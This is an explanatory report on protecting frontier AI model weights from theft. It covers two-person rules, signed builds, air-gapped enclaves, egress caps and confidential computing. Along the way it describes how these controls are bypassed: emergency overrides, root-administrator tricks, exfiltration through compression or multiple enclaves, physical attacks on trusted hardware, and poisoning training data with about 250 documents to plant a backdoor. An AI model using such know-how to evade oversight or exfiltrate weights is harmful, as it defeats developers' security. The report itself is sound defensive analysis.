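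Physical security keys protect against stolen passwords, but malware on an approver's laptop can display a harmless request while submitting a different one for signature. The approver therefore needs to read the request on a separate device that the attacker is unlikely to control as well. If both approvers have the same model of laptop with the same management software, one flaw can expose both. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that gives the attacker every approver's laptop, the risk for ten approvers rises from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent.

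Thiergart and colleagues address the same problem in network equipment by requiring two encryption devices in series wherever data travels between sites. The devices come from different manufacturers, so a fault in one company's product does not expose the traffic. A developer could likewise give each approver a device from a different supplier.

A superior can still pressure an approver who uses a separate device. The approver should therefore work in a different part of the company from the requester and be able to refuse without explaining why to the requester's manager. The draft SL5 rule requires a custodian, who has special duties, to take part, but it does not by itself protect the custodian from a superior's orders.

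The most common failure is that approvers stop reading the requests. Someone who has just seen 500 legitimate requests will probably not study the next one. If approvers accept half of all bad requests, a thief who controls just one of the ten people succeeds half the time, and the overall risk rises from 0.4 per cent to about 5 per cent. That is roughly half the risk with no second approver. Sending approvers fewer requests helps, as does planting an occasional improper request to see who approves it.

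### Why code needs a second person too

An engineer who can deploy code alone can in effect read everything that code can read, including weights the engineer has no permission to open. In the earlier fine-tuning example, the training service reads the weights under its own account. If one engineer can change and deploy that service alone, they can add a few lines that copy the weights elsewhere, and nobody receives an access request to approve.

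Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains how one large company closed this route. Borg is the system that runs Google's software across its data centres. By default, a program reaches sensitive data only after these steps:

1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer approves it before it enters the shared repository.
2. An isolated build system turns the source code into a program. It also produces provenance, a signed certificate that lists the source code, components and settings it used and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result.
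3. Someone asks Borg to run the program under a service identity, a kind of service account.
4. Borg checks the program against the policy for that identity. By default, the program must be traceable to readable source code, and both the code and the settings must come from the repository.
5. If the program passes, Borg issues the credentials for that identity. If not, Borg does not start it, even when the person asking is otherwise authorised.

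The settings matter because an engineer might be able to redirect a legitimate program's output by changing the destination on the command line. Policy changes also count as code changes and need review. At least once a day, Google checks running programs against the current policies and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply.

Google (2019) announced the system as a way to reduce insider risk, and Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still presented it as the company's method. It was therefore in place when Linwei Ding copied Google's chip documents in 2022 and 2023, but it would not have hindered him, because he did not need to run any new code.

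Google also makes an exception for the iterative development of machine-learning code, where it considers human review before deployment unsuitable and relies on "alternative controls" that it does not describe. A researcher who tries ten versions of an experiment in an afternoon cannot wait for a colleague to read each one.

Thiergart and colleagues would impose stricter rules, banning interactive coding inside weight enclaves (the isolated parts of the network that hold the weights) and allowing only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature. Researchers could still run unreviewed experiments elsewhere, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Those who study a model's inner workings would have to work mostly with previously reviewed tools.

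### Signatures on code and on builds

A review rule works only if the system can verify who wrote a change and who approved it. In Git, the most widely used system for recording code changes, the author's name on a commit (a saved change) is just text that anyone can type. A signed commit carries a cryptographic signature made with the author's key, so an intruder cannot submit a change under a colleague's name and then approve it from their own account. The signature does not show whether the code is safe. Approval must also apply to one exact version, or the author could add harmful code after the review.

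Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it required signed commits in the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. It also required extra reviews for some changes and made particular teams responsible for the most critical code. Its model, Claude, helped review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

Anthropic's build process follows Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification that incorporates key ideas from Google's system. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

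| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance for each package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| L2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is the best-known example of tampering during a build. Russian intelligence officers put malware on the company's build system that replaced a source file with an altered one while the software was compiling. Engineers who read the repository would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it.

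A different gap appeared in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A volunteer maintainer known as Jia Tan, who had spent about two years earning trust on the project, published release files containing a build script that was not in the public repository. The script activated a hidden backdoor. A service that built releases only from the repository would have left the script out.

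None of SLSA's build levels requires a second person to read the code. A lone engineer could write a program that copies the weights, and an L3 service would build it and sign an accurate record of its origin. SLSA's *Requirements*, an early draft, included two-person review, but only at the highest of its four levels. The first full version dropped source code to concentrate on builds, and version 1.2 brought source code back in a separate track. According to SLSA, level 2 of that track covers a project's history and provenance, and level 3 covers continuous enforcement of technical controls. A developer that cites a build level as protection against insiders should therefore also say who has to review the source.

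### Emergencies

A two-person rule needs a provision for emergencies, because the second approver may be asleep. An earlier version of NIST's control, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, did not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response. In the current version, NIST only asks organisations to consider the risk of delay in such cases. A separate control, AC-3(10), allows an "audited override" when human life or an organisation's critical work is threatened.

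An engineer can override Google's usual checks by setting a flag and giving a reason when deploying a program. Google records the reason and a snapshot of the code, and alerts its central security team and the team that owns the service identity. This is sensible for restoring a broken service, but it relies on detecting misuse instead of preventing it. An insider willing to be caught could use the override to steal the weights before anyone read the alert.

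A developer can limit what one person may do alone in an emergency. Engineers may urgently need to restart a training run, go back to an earlier version of a program or shut a machine down, but they are unlikely to need to copy the weights to a new place within minutes. One person could therefore be allowed to stop systems and restore versions that colleagues have already reviewed, while exporting weights would always take two people.

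For the remaining cases, a rota of approvers is usually enough. If three approvers are on call and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that at least one answers in that time is 99.2 per cent. Exceptions tend to accumulate, and an attacker may find one forgotten exception more useful than a flaw in the rule. In May 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished tasks.

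### Executives and root administrators

NIST lets each organisation decide who may use an audited override, so a company could name its chief executive and still satisfy the control. For model weights, that would undo the rule that no executive can authorise a release alone. The simplest arrangement is to leave executives off the list of approvers and give no one a personal override.

Root administrators, who can do anything on a particular machine, are a more practical worry because they may be able to override the rule without the company's permission. On the server that runs the approval software, they could add a fictitious approver or reduce the number of approvals needed to one. Changes to that server, like changes to the access rules, therefore need a second person's approval. Another NIST control, which Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces, requires two approvals to move or delete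 audit records.

Splitting the key stops any one administrator from decrypting stored weights. It gives no protection once a server has decrypted them to run the model, because a root administrator on that server may be able to read them from memory. A developer can reduce this risk by giving nobody a standing root login on these servers. When a server fails, engineers replace it with a fresh copy built from reviewed code instead of logging in to repair it. If a cloud company owns the hardware, its administrators may still be able to access the memory from below the operating system.

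## Network segmentation and limits on outgoing data

A root administrator who has read a model's weights from a server's memory still has to get them out of the company. Developers can make this harder by dividing the network into parts, cutting the most sensitive parts off from the internet, and capping how fast data can leave them.

### Segments, microsegments and air gaps

Segmentation divides a network into parts and sends all traffic between them through a checkpoint, such as a firewall, that allows only the traffic its rules list. A developer might keep office laptops, the training cluster and the servers that answer customers in separate segments. Microsegmentation works on a much smaller scale, with a gateway in front of one server or a few. Rose and colleagues describe it as one way to build a zero-trust network. An air gap is stricter because the protected network has no connection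 to any outside network, so data crosses only when somebody carries it.

In 2013, thieves entered the network of the American retailer Target with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Weak segmentation let them reach the tills, which the contractor's account had no need to access, and take about 40 million card numbers.

The designs differ in how far an intruder gets with one stolen account. Take a company with 5,000 servers, and an intruder who controls a researcher's account and laptop:

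| Design | What the intruder can reach |
|---|---|
| One open network | All 5,000 servers, including any with unrepaired flaws |
| 50 equal segments | About 100 servers, plus whatever the checkpoints let through |
| Microsegmentation | Only the services that the researcher may use |
| Air gap | Nothing from outside; from a terminal inside, whatever the internal rules allow, with no network route for sending it out |

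In every row, the intruder keeps the account's permissions, so segmentation only stops the theft from spreading to systems the researcher never used.

An air gap works best against remote attackers. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified military network that had no open connection to the internet. She was authorised to use the network and carried the files out on a rewritable CD.

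### The layout in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues combine all of these ideas. Their outer boundary is an air-gapped network on which the company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. The network is separated from all others and contains no server that the public can reach. It can include offices and data centres in different cities, joined by encrypted links.

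The weight enclaves sit inside a larger isolated network and are also isolated from the rest of it. They hold every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and running the model and for studying its inner workings. Less dangerous models and the research experiments that AI models write and run stay outside the enclaves. Weights that left an enclave would still be on the larger network, which has no outside connection.

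The enclaves ban unsigned code and interactive coding, which makes a stolen account less useful to a thief. The thief cannot try commands until one copies the weights, and instead has to get a copying program through testing and signing.

Each enclave occupies a single facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly to each other. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

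All equipment on the air-gapped network, including the terminals where people work, must be in the guarded Red Zones, which nobody may occupy alone. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. The rooms have no windows unless safety rules require them. The walls muffle speech and block radio signals, and Red Zone rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even when the traffic is encrypted.

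This layout makes staffing difficult because every researcher who uses the network has to work in a Red Zone, where anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort. A company with 500 such researchers would have to either vet most of them to SenL-5, the highest grade, or employ a great many escorts. Vetting that many people would make the grade much less exclusive, and escorting them every day would be hard to sustain.

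### Bringing data in

An air-gapped network still needs training data and software from outside, and these can carry an attack. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably crossed an air gap on a USB drive. For an AI developer, the danger includes poisoned training data and text that hijacks a model when the model reads it. Thiergart and colleagues would put everything from outside through a staging area:

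1. The company receives the data on machines physically separate from its internal systems.
2. Automated detectors examine it for poisoned examples and other hostile content. They cover text, images, audio, video and code, and apply stricter thresholds to riskier material such as training data.
3. Data that passes can move to the internal network. Anything that a detector flags or cannot classify goes into quarantine.
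4. People decide what to do with the quarantined data, reviewing either all of it or a sample large enough to show how well the detectors work.
5. The company records which version of the detectors screened each item, so that it can scan old data again when the detectors improve.

The volume of data makes human review labor-intensive. If a developer imports a billion documents and the detectors wrongly flag one in 1,000, reviewers must read a million harmless documents. At a minute each, that is about nine years of work for one person.

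Missed documents are the worse problem. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. If an attacker slipped 10,000 such documents into public data and a detector caught 97 per cent of them, 300 would remain. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and ask companies to pay for research into better ones. The staging area reliably ensures that nothing enters without screening, but the screening is still weak.

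### How an egress limit works

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected environment. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if, for example, only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it over the network. This is true whether the thief is an outsider, a bribed engineer or the chief executive, and whatever flaw or password they used. Unlike access rules, the limit doesn't depend on judging correctly whom to trust.

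The method suits model weights because they are very large and the useful things a model produces are small. The time a thief needs is

time = size / rate.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB, or 10^12 bytes. An ordinary office connection of 1 Gbit/s carries 125 million bytes a second, so someone could copy out the whole model in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. To make the copy take a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, the developer has to cap the outgoing rate at about 32,000 bytes a second. A token of text takes up about 4 bytes, so under that cap the connection can still carry about 8,000 tokens of answers a second.

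| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 TB | Text the line can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 31 million tokens a second |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 250,000 tokens a second |
| 32 kB/s | 1 year | 8,000 tokens a second |
| 3.2 kB/s | 10 years | 800 tokens a second |

For people who read the model's answers, 8,000 tokens a second is more than enough. Shared among 2,000 researchers, it gives each about 260,000 words a day, more than twice what someone could read in eight hours at 250 words a minute.

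The company also has more time to notice a slow theft. If the security team has a 1 per cent chance of spotting the theft on any given day, a thief who needs two hours will almost certainly succeed, but one who needs a year has less than a 3 per cent chance of finishing before anyone notices.

A cap on outgoing data offers no protection against a server's administrator if it is just a setting on that server. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the cap at the enclave's boundary, so that it holds even if every other control fails and nobody notices the attempt. They have not proposed a figure, because the right one depends on the size of the model and the attackers a company expects. Replacing the hardware that enforces the cap should also require two people.

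### Other ways out

This calculation holds only if the capped line is the only way out for data. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, so someone could hide one in a shoe and carry out in a minute as much data as the line would send in a year. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made an early public case for these caps and described the building they would need. It would have thick concrete walls and a single entrance, and guards would search and scan everyone who left. Several independent devices would count the outgoing data, some of them built from unusual hardware in case the standard parts contained a backdoor. Thieves could still drill through a wall or bribe a builder, but they would have to come to the site.

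Removable media are a particular difficulty for the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues require any transfer too big for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. A courier who carries one 2 TB drive a day moves over 700 times as much data as a 32 kB/s line. Protecting those transfers then depends on the encryption and on keeping the key from anyone who handles a drive.

Several enclaves can also weaken the cap if each holds a copy of the same model. A thief who controlled four of them could take a different quarter of the weights from each, so a theft that should take a year under the cap would take three months. A company with several enclaves should therefore divide one allowance among them.

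The third assumption is that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. This fails for small models, since a 20 GB model can leave in about a week at 32 kB a second. Thiergart and colleagues say that companies need other controls where the assumption does not hold. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that compression shortens the time needed to steal a model of any size, so a developer should base the cap on the smallest useful copy a thief could make.

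A cap on outgoing data can't stop someone from leaking an idea that fits in one message. The roughly 2,000 pages of evidence from Linwei Ding's trial would be about 6 MB as plain text, which would take a little over three minutes to send over a 32 kB/s line. A training recipe described in a few paragraphs would take a fraction of a second. Developers still have to rely on compartments to protect algorithmic insights.

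### Researchers and customers

A company that uses a model only for its own research can avoid sending nearly all its data across the capped connection. Researchers can work next to the data centre, and programs that need a lot of data can run inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, which cuts the traffic by 95 per cent if the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for every 500 tokens of answer. Another of their suggestions is to send out only a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside then carries out. They design mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research, because they expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

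Outgoing data is much harder to limit when a model serves the public. Redwood Research cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, and assumes that a tenth of them came from GPT-4, its best model at the time. That would be about 53 GB of text a day, so legitimate answers would add up to the size of a 1 TB model every 19 days. A cap low enough to hold back the weights for a year would have been too low to let those answers through uncompressed. OpenAI's traffic has grown a great deal since.

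Compressing the answers is the main proposal for closing this gap. In Redwood's scheme, the strong model runs in an inner data centre behind the cap. A weaker model, which the company can afford to lose, runs both there and in an outer data centre that deals with customers:

1. The outer data centre sends the customer's question in.
2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. The inner data centre encodes the answer according to how well the weak model would have predicted each token, and sends only the code.
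4. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weak model to turn the code back into text.

A token to which the weak model gives probability *p* takes about −log2(*p*) bits to encode. A token with a probability of 90 per cent takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 per cent takes 6.6 bits. Much of any answer is predictable, so the average per token can be low.

Redwood Research tests the idea on a deliberately extravagant example, in which a future model of 100 TB writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. The result depends almost entirely on the compression:

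| Size of each token | Total sent | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes (plain text) | 3,200 TB | 32 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | The same size |
| 0.1 bits | 10 TB | A tenth of the size |

An experiment for the post, using small models, compressed outputs to less than 1 bit per token, but the results suggested that reaching 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures. The post's author, who says he is not a security expert, gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves would have to defeat a data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful defence.

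Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, have since tried a more radical method. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and the much larger Opus answers them. Only the ten answers, ten bits in all, have to cross the boundary. With these answers, Haiku solved between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone could not, depending on the test.

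These figures overstate what ten bits can carry. Opus could see the correct solution when it answered, which it could not do with a real customer. Much of the improvement also came from Haiku checking its own work. On a set of programming problems, Haiku recovered 38 per cent with Opus's answers and 36 per cent when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it did better without Opus. The tests used problems with a definite right answer, so they are weak evidence about requests for advice or a long document.

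The less ambitious methods in the same study look more useful for now. Adapting the predicting model to a conversation's subject halved the size of losslessly compressed text, to about a tenth of the original by Rinberg and colleagues' measure. A tenfold reduction would let a developer lower its cap on outgoing data tenfold without refusing any customers. That reduction would not be enough for the busiest models, and the same techniques would help a thief send more stolen text over the same connection.

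A cap on outgoing data can make theft harder even if it is too high to rule it out. Thieves cannot easily use all of a public service's traffic, because most answers go to real customers who would notice if they received nonsense. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining limits on volume with fixed formats for outgoing messages and a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which a server may send a message only in reply to a request. Data can then leave only if somebody outside keeps requesting it, which gives the company accounts to investigate.

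### What isolation costs

Limiting outgoing data to 32 kB/s slows debugging. An engineer who wants to examine the memory of a crashed chip, perhaps 100 GB, would wait over a month to receive it. Researchers who study a model's inner workings have the same problem with much smaller samples. In a model with 100 layers, each producing 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, the numbers for a single token total 3.3 MB and would take more than a minute and a half to send.

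Engineers therefore have to diagnose faults inside the enclave, where they cannot program interactively. If each new diagnostic tool takes four hours to test and sign, and an engineer has to try ten before finding a fault, the approvals add 40 hours. A good set of approved tools would reduce the delay, but the faults that take longest to find are often those that nobody has written a tool for.

Limits on outgoing data may make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Developers sometimes divide a training run between data centres because no single site has enough chips or electricity, and Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model this way. The sites must regularly exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that each has calculated. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 TB. Conventional training exchanges gradients every few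 seconds, but a line limited to 32 kB/s would take two years to complete a single exchange.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the one-building rule might rule out training of this kind. They mention one alternative, which they call speculative. Each site would train separately by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts), and the sites would exchange gradients once a day on physical media. A developer that expects to need several sites for its largest models would have to find a method that works with so few exchanges or build one much larger site. Sites that large take years to plan, which is a good reason to raise the problem in an early draft.

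The rule may not need to be this strict. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they ask for evidence that might change the requirement. But the draft also allows a link between a San Francisco office and a distant data centre, which would be at risk too if long-distance links between enclaves are unsafe. The office link would not carry the weights, but it would carry research that a rival could use.

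### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic provides the clearest public example of a developer limiting outgoing data. In May 2025, it reported putting "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the systems that hold its weights. The company considered these controls more unusual and experimental than the others it had introduced.

Anthropic's controls on outgoing data were weaker than the hard cap in the draft SL5 standard because they relied on detection. Anthropic said that its security systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use revealed a possible theft. It aimed to lower the limits over time until copying the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

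Even before its limits on outgoing data were tight, Anthropic found that introducing them forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. This is plausible, because a company has to find out what all its outgoing traffic is for before it can cap it.

The May 2025 report also said that the weights might eventually have to move to air-gapped networks, and presented the controls as a step in that direction. But a year later, in a May update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. It also moved the target date for the first phase of its more ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026, so that staff could work on broader improvements first.

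Thiergart and colleagues are planning for 2028 or 2029, so an air gap could be possible by then even if it is not feasible within the one to two years Anthropic considered. However, Anthropic also said that powerful AI might arrive within that period. If Anthropic is right on both points, its most dangerous models will exist before the isolated networks meant to hold them, and it will have to rely more on bandwidth limits on connected networks.

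## Encryption, keys and attested hardware

A cap on outgoing data slows thieves down, and encryption can make the files they steal useless as long as they don't also get the key. Encryption scrambles a file using a key, a long random number, and no known method can recover the file without the key in any practical time. But a chip cannot run an encrypted model, so the weights have to be decrypted while the model is running.

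### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Weights are at rest on a disk, in transit on a cable between machines, and in use while a processor works with them.

| State | Where the weights are | Usual protection | Who can still read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Checkpoint stores and backups | Encrypted files or disks | Anyone who can get the key |
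| In transit | Links between servers or sites | Encrypted connections | Administrators of the machines at either end |
| In use | Server memory, chips and the wiring between them | Often none | Anyone who controls the server or can tap its hardware |

Encrypting data at rest and in transit protects against someone who steals a drive or taps a cable, but it does little against whoever administers the server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that on an ordinary server the weights, the user's questions and the model's answers are all readable during computation. A hostile operating system or hypervisor (the program that divides one server into several virtual machines) could copy them. When a model serves customers, its weights are normally exposed in this way day and night, because they stay in the memory of many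 servers.

Mathematicians know how to compute on data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry published the first complete scheme in 2009, but these methods are still far too slow for large language models.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data from the machine's own operators while the data is being processed. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. An AI server usually needs two that work together, one on the CPU (the general-purpose processor), which runs the operating system, and one on the GPUs, which do most of the model's arithmetic. Intel calls its current CPU version TDX, AMD calls its version SEV-SNP, and Nvidia builds a confidential mode into its GPUs.

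The sequence below combines ACM Queue's account of Nvidia's H100 chip with the usual way of releasing a key:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip, for instance by setting microscopic fuses. This is the hardware root of trust. The key stays in the chip, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that lets others recognise its signature.
2. The server starts up. Before each piece of software runs, the hardware records its fingerprint, a short number computed from its contents that changes if a single byte changes.
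3. The GPU and the protected part of the CPU set up an encrypted session, so that nobody can read what passes between them.
4. The developer's key service, on a different machine, asks for proof of what is running. It includes a fresh random number so that nobody can answer with an old report.
5. The chips sign a report containing the fingerprints and that number. This is attestation.
6. The key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
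7. If everything matches, the key service sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only this environment can open it.
8. The environment decrypts the weights in memory that the hardware closes to everything outside, including the host's operating system and hypervisor.

The list of approved fingerprints connects this process to code review, because an engineer who alters a program also has to get the new version's fingerprint onto the list, which should require a second person's approval.

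### An administrator tries to read the weights

Suppose a developer rents a server from a cloud company, and one of the company's administrators decides to steal the developer's model. The administrator has full rights over the host's operating system and hypervisor.

| What the administrator tries | Ordinary server | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights file from the disk | Gets an encrypted file, and can look for the key in memory | Gets an encrypted file; the key is in closed memory |
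| Read the server's memory | Gets the weights | Gets scrambled data or an error |
| Record traffic between CPU and GPU | Gets the weights | Gets scrambled data |
| Restart the server with a program that prints the weights | Gets the weights | The fingerprint is wrong, so no key arrives |
| Switch the server off | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Open the case and attach a device to the memory | Gets the weights | May succeed, because vendors do not promise to prevent this |

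The protection in the middle rows depends on the chips working as designed, and some have not. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated a software-only attack on AMD's system that gave a malicious host full access to supposedly protected memory and could also forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to concern the same flaw, lists fixes for the affected processors. Attestation reports normally include the version of the chip's built-in software, so a key service can turn away machines that have not installed a fix, but this gives no protection before anyone reports the flaw.

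### Who must still be trusted

Confidential computing removes the cloud administrator from the list of people a developer has to trust and leaves three groups on it.

Trust starts with the chip maker, because the key service relies on the maker's signature. Someone who stole the maker's signing keys could certify a fake chip. The maker's firmware, the software built into the chip, also enforces all the other protections, and outsiders can inspect little of it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how Nvidia's system works from scattered documents and experiments, because only the kernel module had public source code, and it offers only reasoned speculation about some components. Chip makers can also be involved in checking the attestation reports. Intel describes a service that verifies the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to a service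 run by Nvidia.

Security depends just as much on who controls the key service. Anyone who can add a fingerprint to the approved list without anyone else's approval can write a program that exports the weights, approve it and receive the key. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a cloud company's staff, who have no say over that list, than against the developer's own staff. It protects against the developer's staff only if different people administer servers, write code and approve fingerprints.

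The third group is the people who wrote the approved code. Attestation identifies the running program but does not establish that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the hardware will protect it just as it would a sound program.

Even flawless pieces of code may leak data in combination. An AI chip runs a model as a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or copying a result. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host could arrange individually harmless operations into a sequence that carries data out, and that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest that the chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, a developer could join the operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks leaks anything. This wouldn't require the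 chip maker's help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated.

### Keeping keys in hardware modules

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys. A program sends it data to decrypt or sign and gets back the result, while the key stays inside the device. The US government standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. At Level 3, a module must respond to tampering, typically by erasing its keys when someone opens the cover.

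These modules are too slow to process whole models. At an illustrative 10 MB a second, decrypting 1 TB of weights would take about 28 hours. Companies therefore use two layers of keys:

1. An ordinary server creates a new data key, 32 bytes long, and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
2. The module encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the module.
3. The server stores the encrypted data key beside the checkpoint and erases the readable copy.
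4. When an approved machine needs the checkpoint, the module decrypts the 32-byte data key, and the key service passes it on after attestation.

With this arrangement, a developer that replaces its master key has to re-encrypt only the small data keys, not terabytes of weights. It can also retire an old checkpoint by destroying the checkpoint's data key, which makes every stored copy unreadable, including forgotten backups.

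A hardware security module stops people from copying the master key, but an intruder who can send it commands can still use it to decrypt a data key. The rules for accepting requests, such as requiring a valid attestation report or two people's approval, therefore matter as much as the module's casing. The company also needs a backup of the master key, because a fire that destroyed the only module would make the weights permanently unreadable. It can keep a second module elsewhere or split the key between custodians.

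Thiergart and colleagues want similar protection on the AI chips themselves. Each chip in a weight enclave would have a secure element, a small separate store for keys that the host computer cannot reach. They require the devices that encrypt traffic between sites to meet at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. They would prefer equipment certified by the US National Security Agency for classified data, but only the government and its contractors can get it.

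### What today's hardware does not cover

The draft SL5 standard identifies a structural weakness in Blackwell, the Nvidia GPU generation after the H100. Thiergart and colleagues write that Blackwell relies on the CPU's protected environment to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection also breaks the GPU's. They want the AI chip itself to block the host's access, even when the host is completely compromised.

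Data inside the GPU is another weak point. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 it tested does not encrypt the memory it computes from. Asad and Grunseid describe Blackwell as encrypting weights in GPU memory as well, though they did not test this. Either way, the processor has to work on unencrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection around the computing cores and any memory that holds unencrypted data. A chip that detected tampering might erase its data.

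Commercial threat models, the lists of attacks that makers promise to resist, exclude physical attacks. Three of these became public in autumn 2025, all using a device that sits between a server's memory and the slot it plugs into:

- WireTap and Battering RAM extracted secrets from protected servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the hardware cost less than 50 euros.
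- TEE.fail did the same to servers with DDR5, the current type. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel, which a rogue administrator may already control. SecurityWeek reports that it broke Nvidia's GPU attestation too, because that attestation rests on the CPU's protected environment.

The chipmakers mostly replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel left its position on physical attacks unchanged. On WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it would not list a vulnerability, but that an integrity feature on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD also ruled out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It has made at least one exception,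 issuing protections in December 2025 for a different physical attack, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while maintaining that the attack was out of scope.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the way CPUs encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can fix. It adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, because someone has to install a device. But insiders have the easiest access. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers' list of possible attackers includes rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and anyone who can alter memory modules during manufacture or shipping. A developer that relies on confidential computing still needs the guards, escorts and two-person rule.

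Even a developer that guards its own data centres may be vulnerable. Intel acknowledges that both DDR4 attacks can expose the keys that its older SGX system uses to sign attestation reports. An attacker could buy a server, extract its signing key and use it to sign a report that falsely describes an unprotected machine as protected. A key service that accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip might then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The service should therefore accept reports only from chips that the developer knows are in its guarded buildings. Intel says that owners can use the certificates they hold to show which platforms they control.

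### Removing the CPU from the design

Some researchers have tried to avoid trusting the CPU at all. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, describe a prototype built on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a chip designed for AI. Everything else in the server is untrusted, including the CPU, the operating system and the drivers:

1. The chip starts with firmware signed by its manufacturer and proves its identity directly to the model's owner and to the user.
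2. They send it the model and the data in encrypted form. The host passes these along without being able to read them.
3. The chip removes the host's access to the part of its memory that it will use, and only then decrypts anything.
4. Before the model starts, the chip checks its code and the sequence of operations, so the host cannot slip in an instruction to copy data out.
5. The chip runs the model and encrypts the results before it lets the host reach that memory again.

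This addresses both Blackwell's dependence on the CPU and harmful combinations of operations. It should also weaken attacks on a server's main memory, since the weights are encrypted whenever they pass through it. Dhar and colleagues changed the chip's firmware but not its hardware, and AI programmers would not need to rewrite their code.

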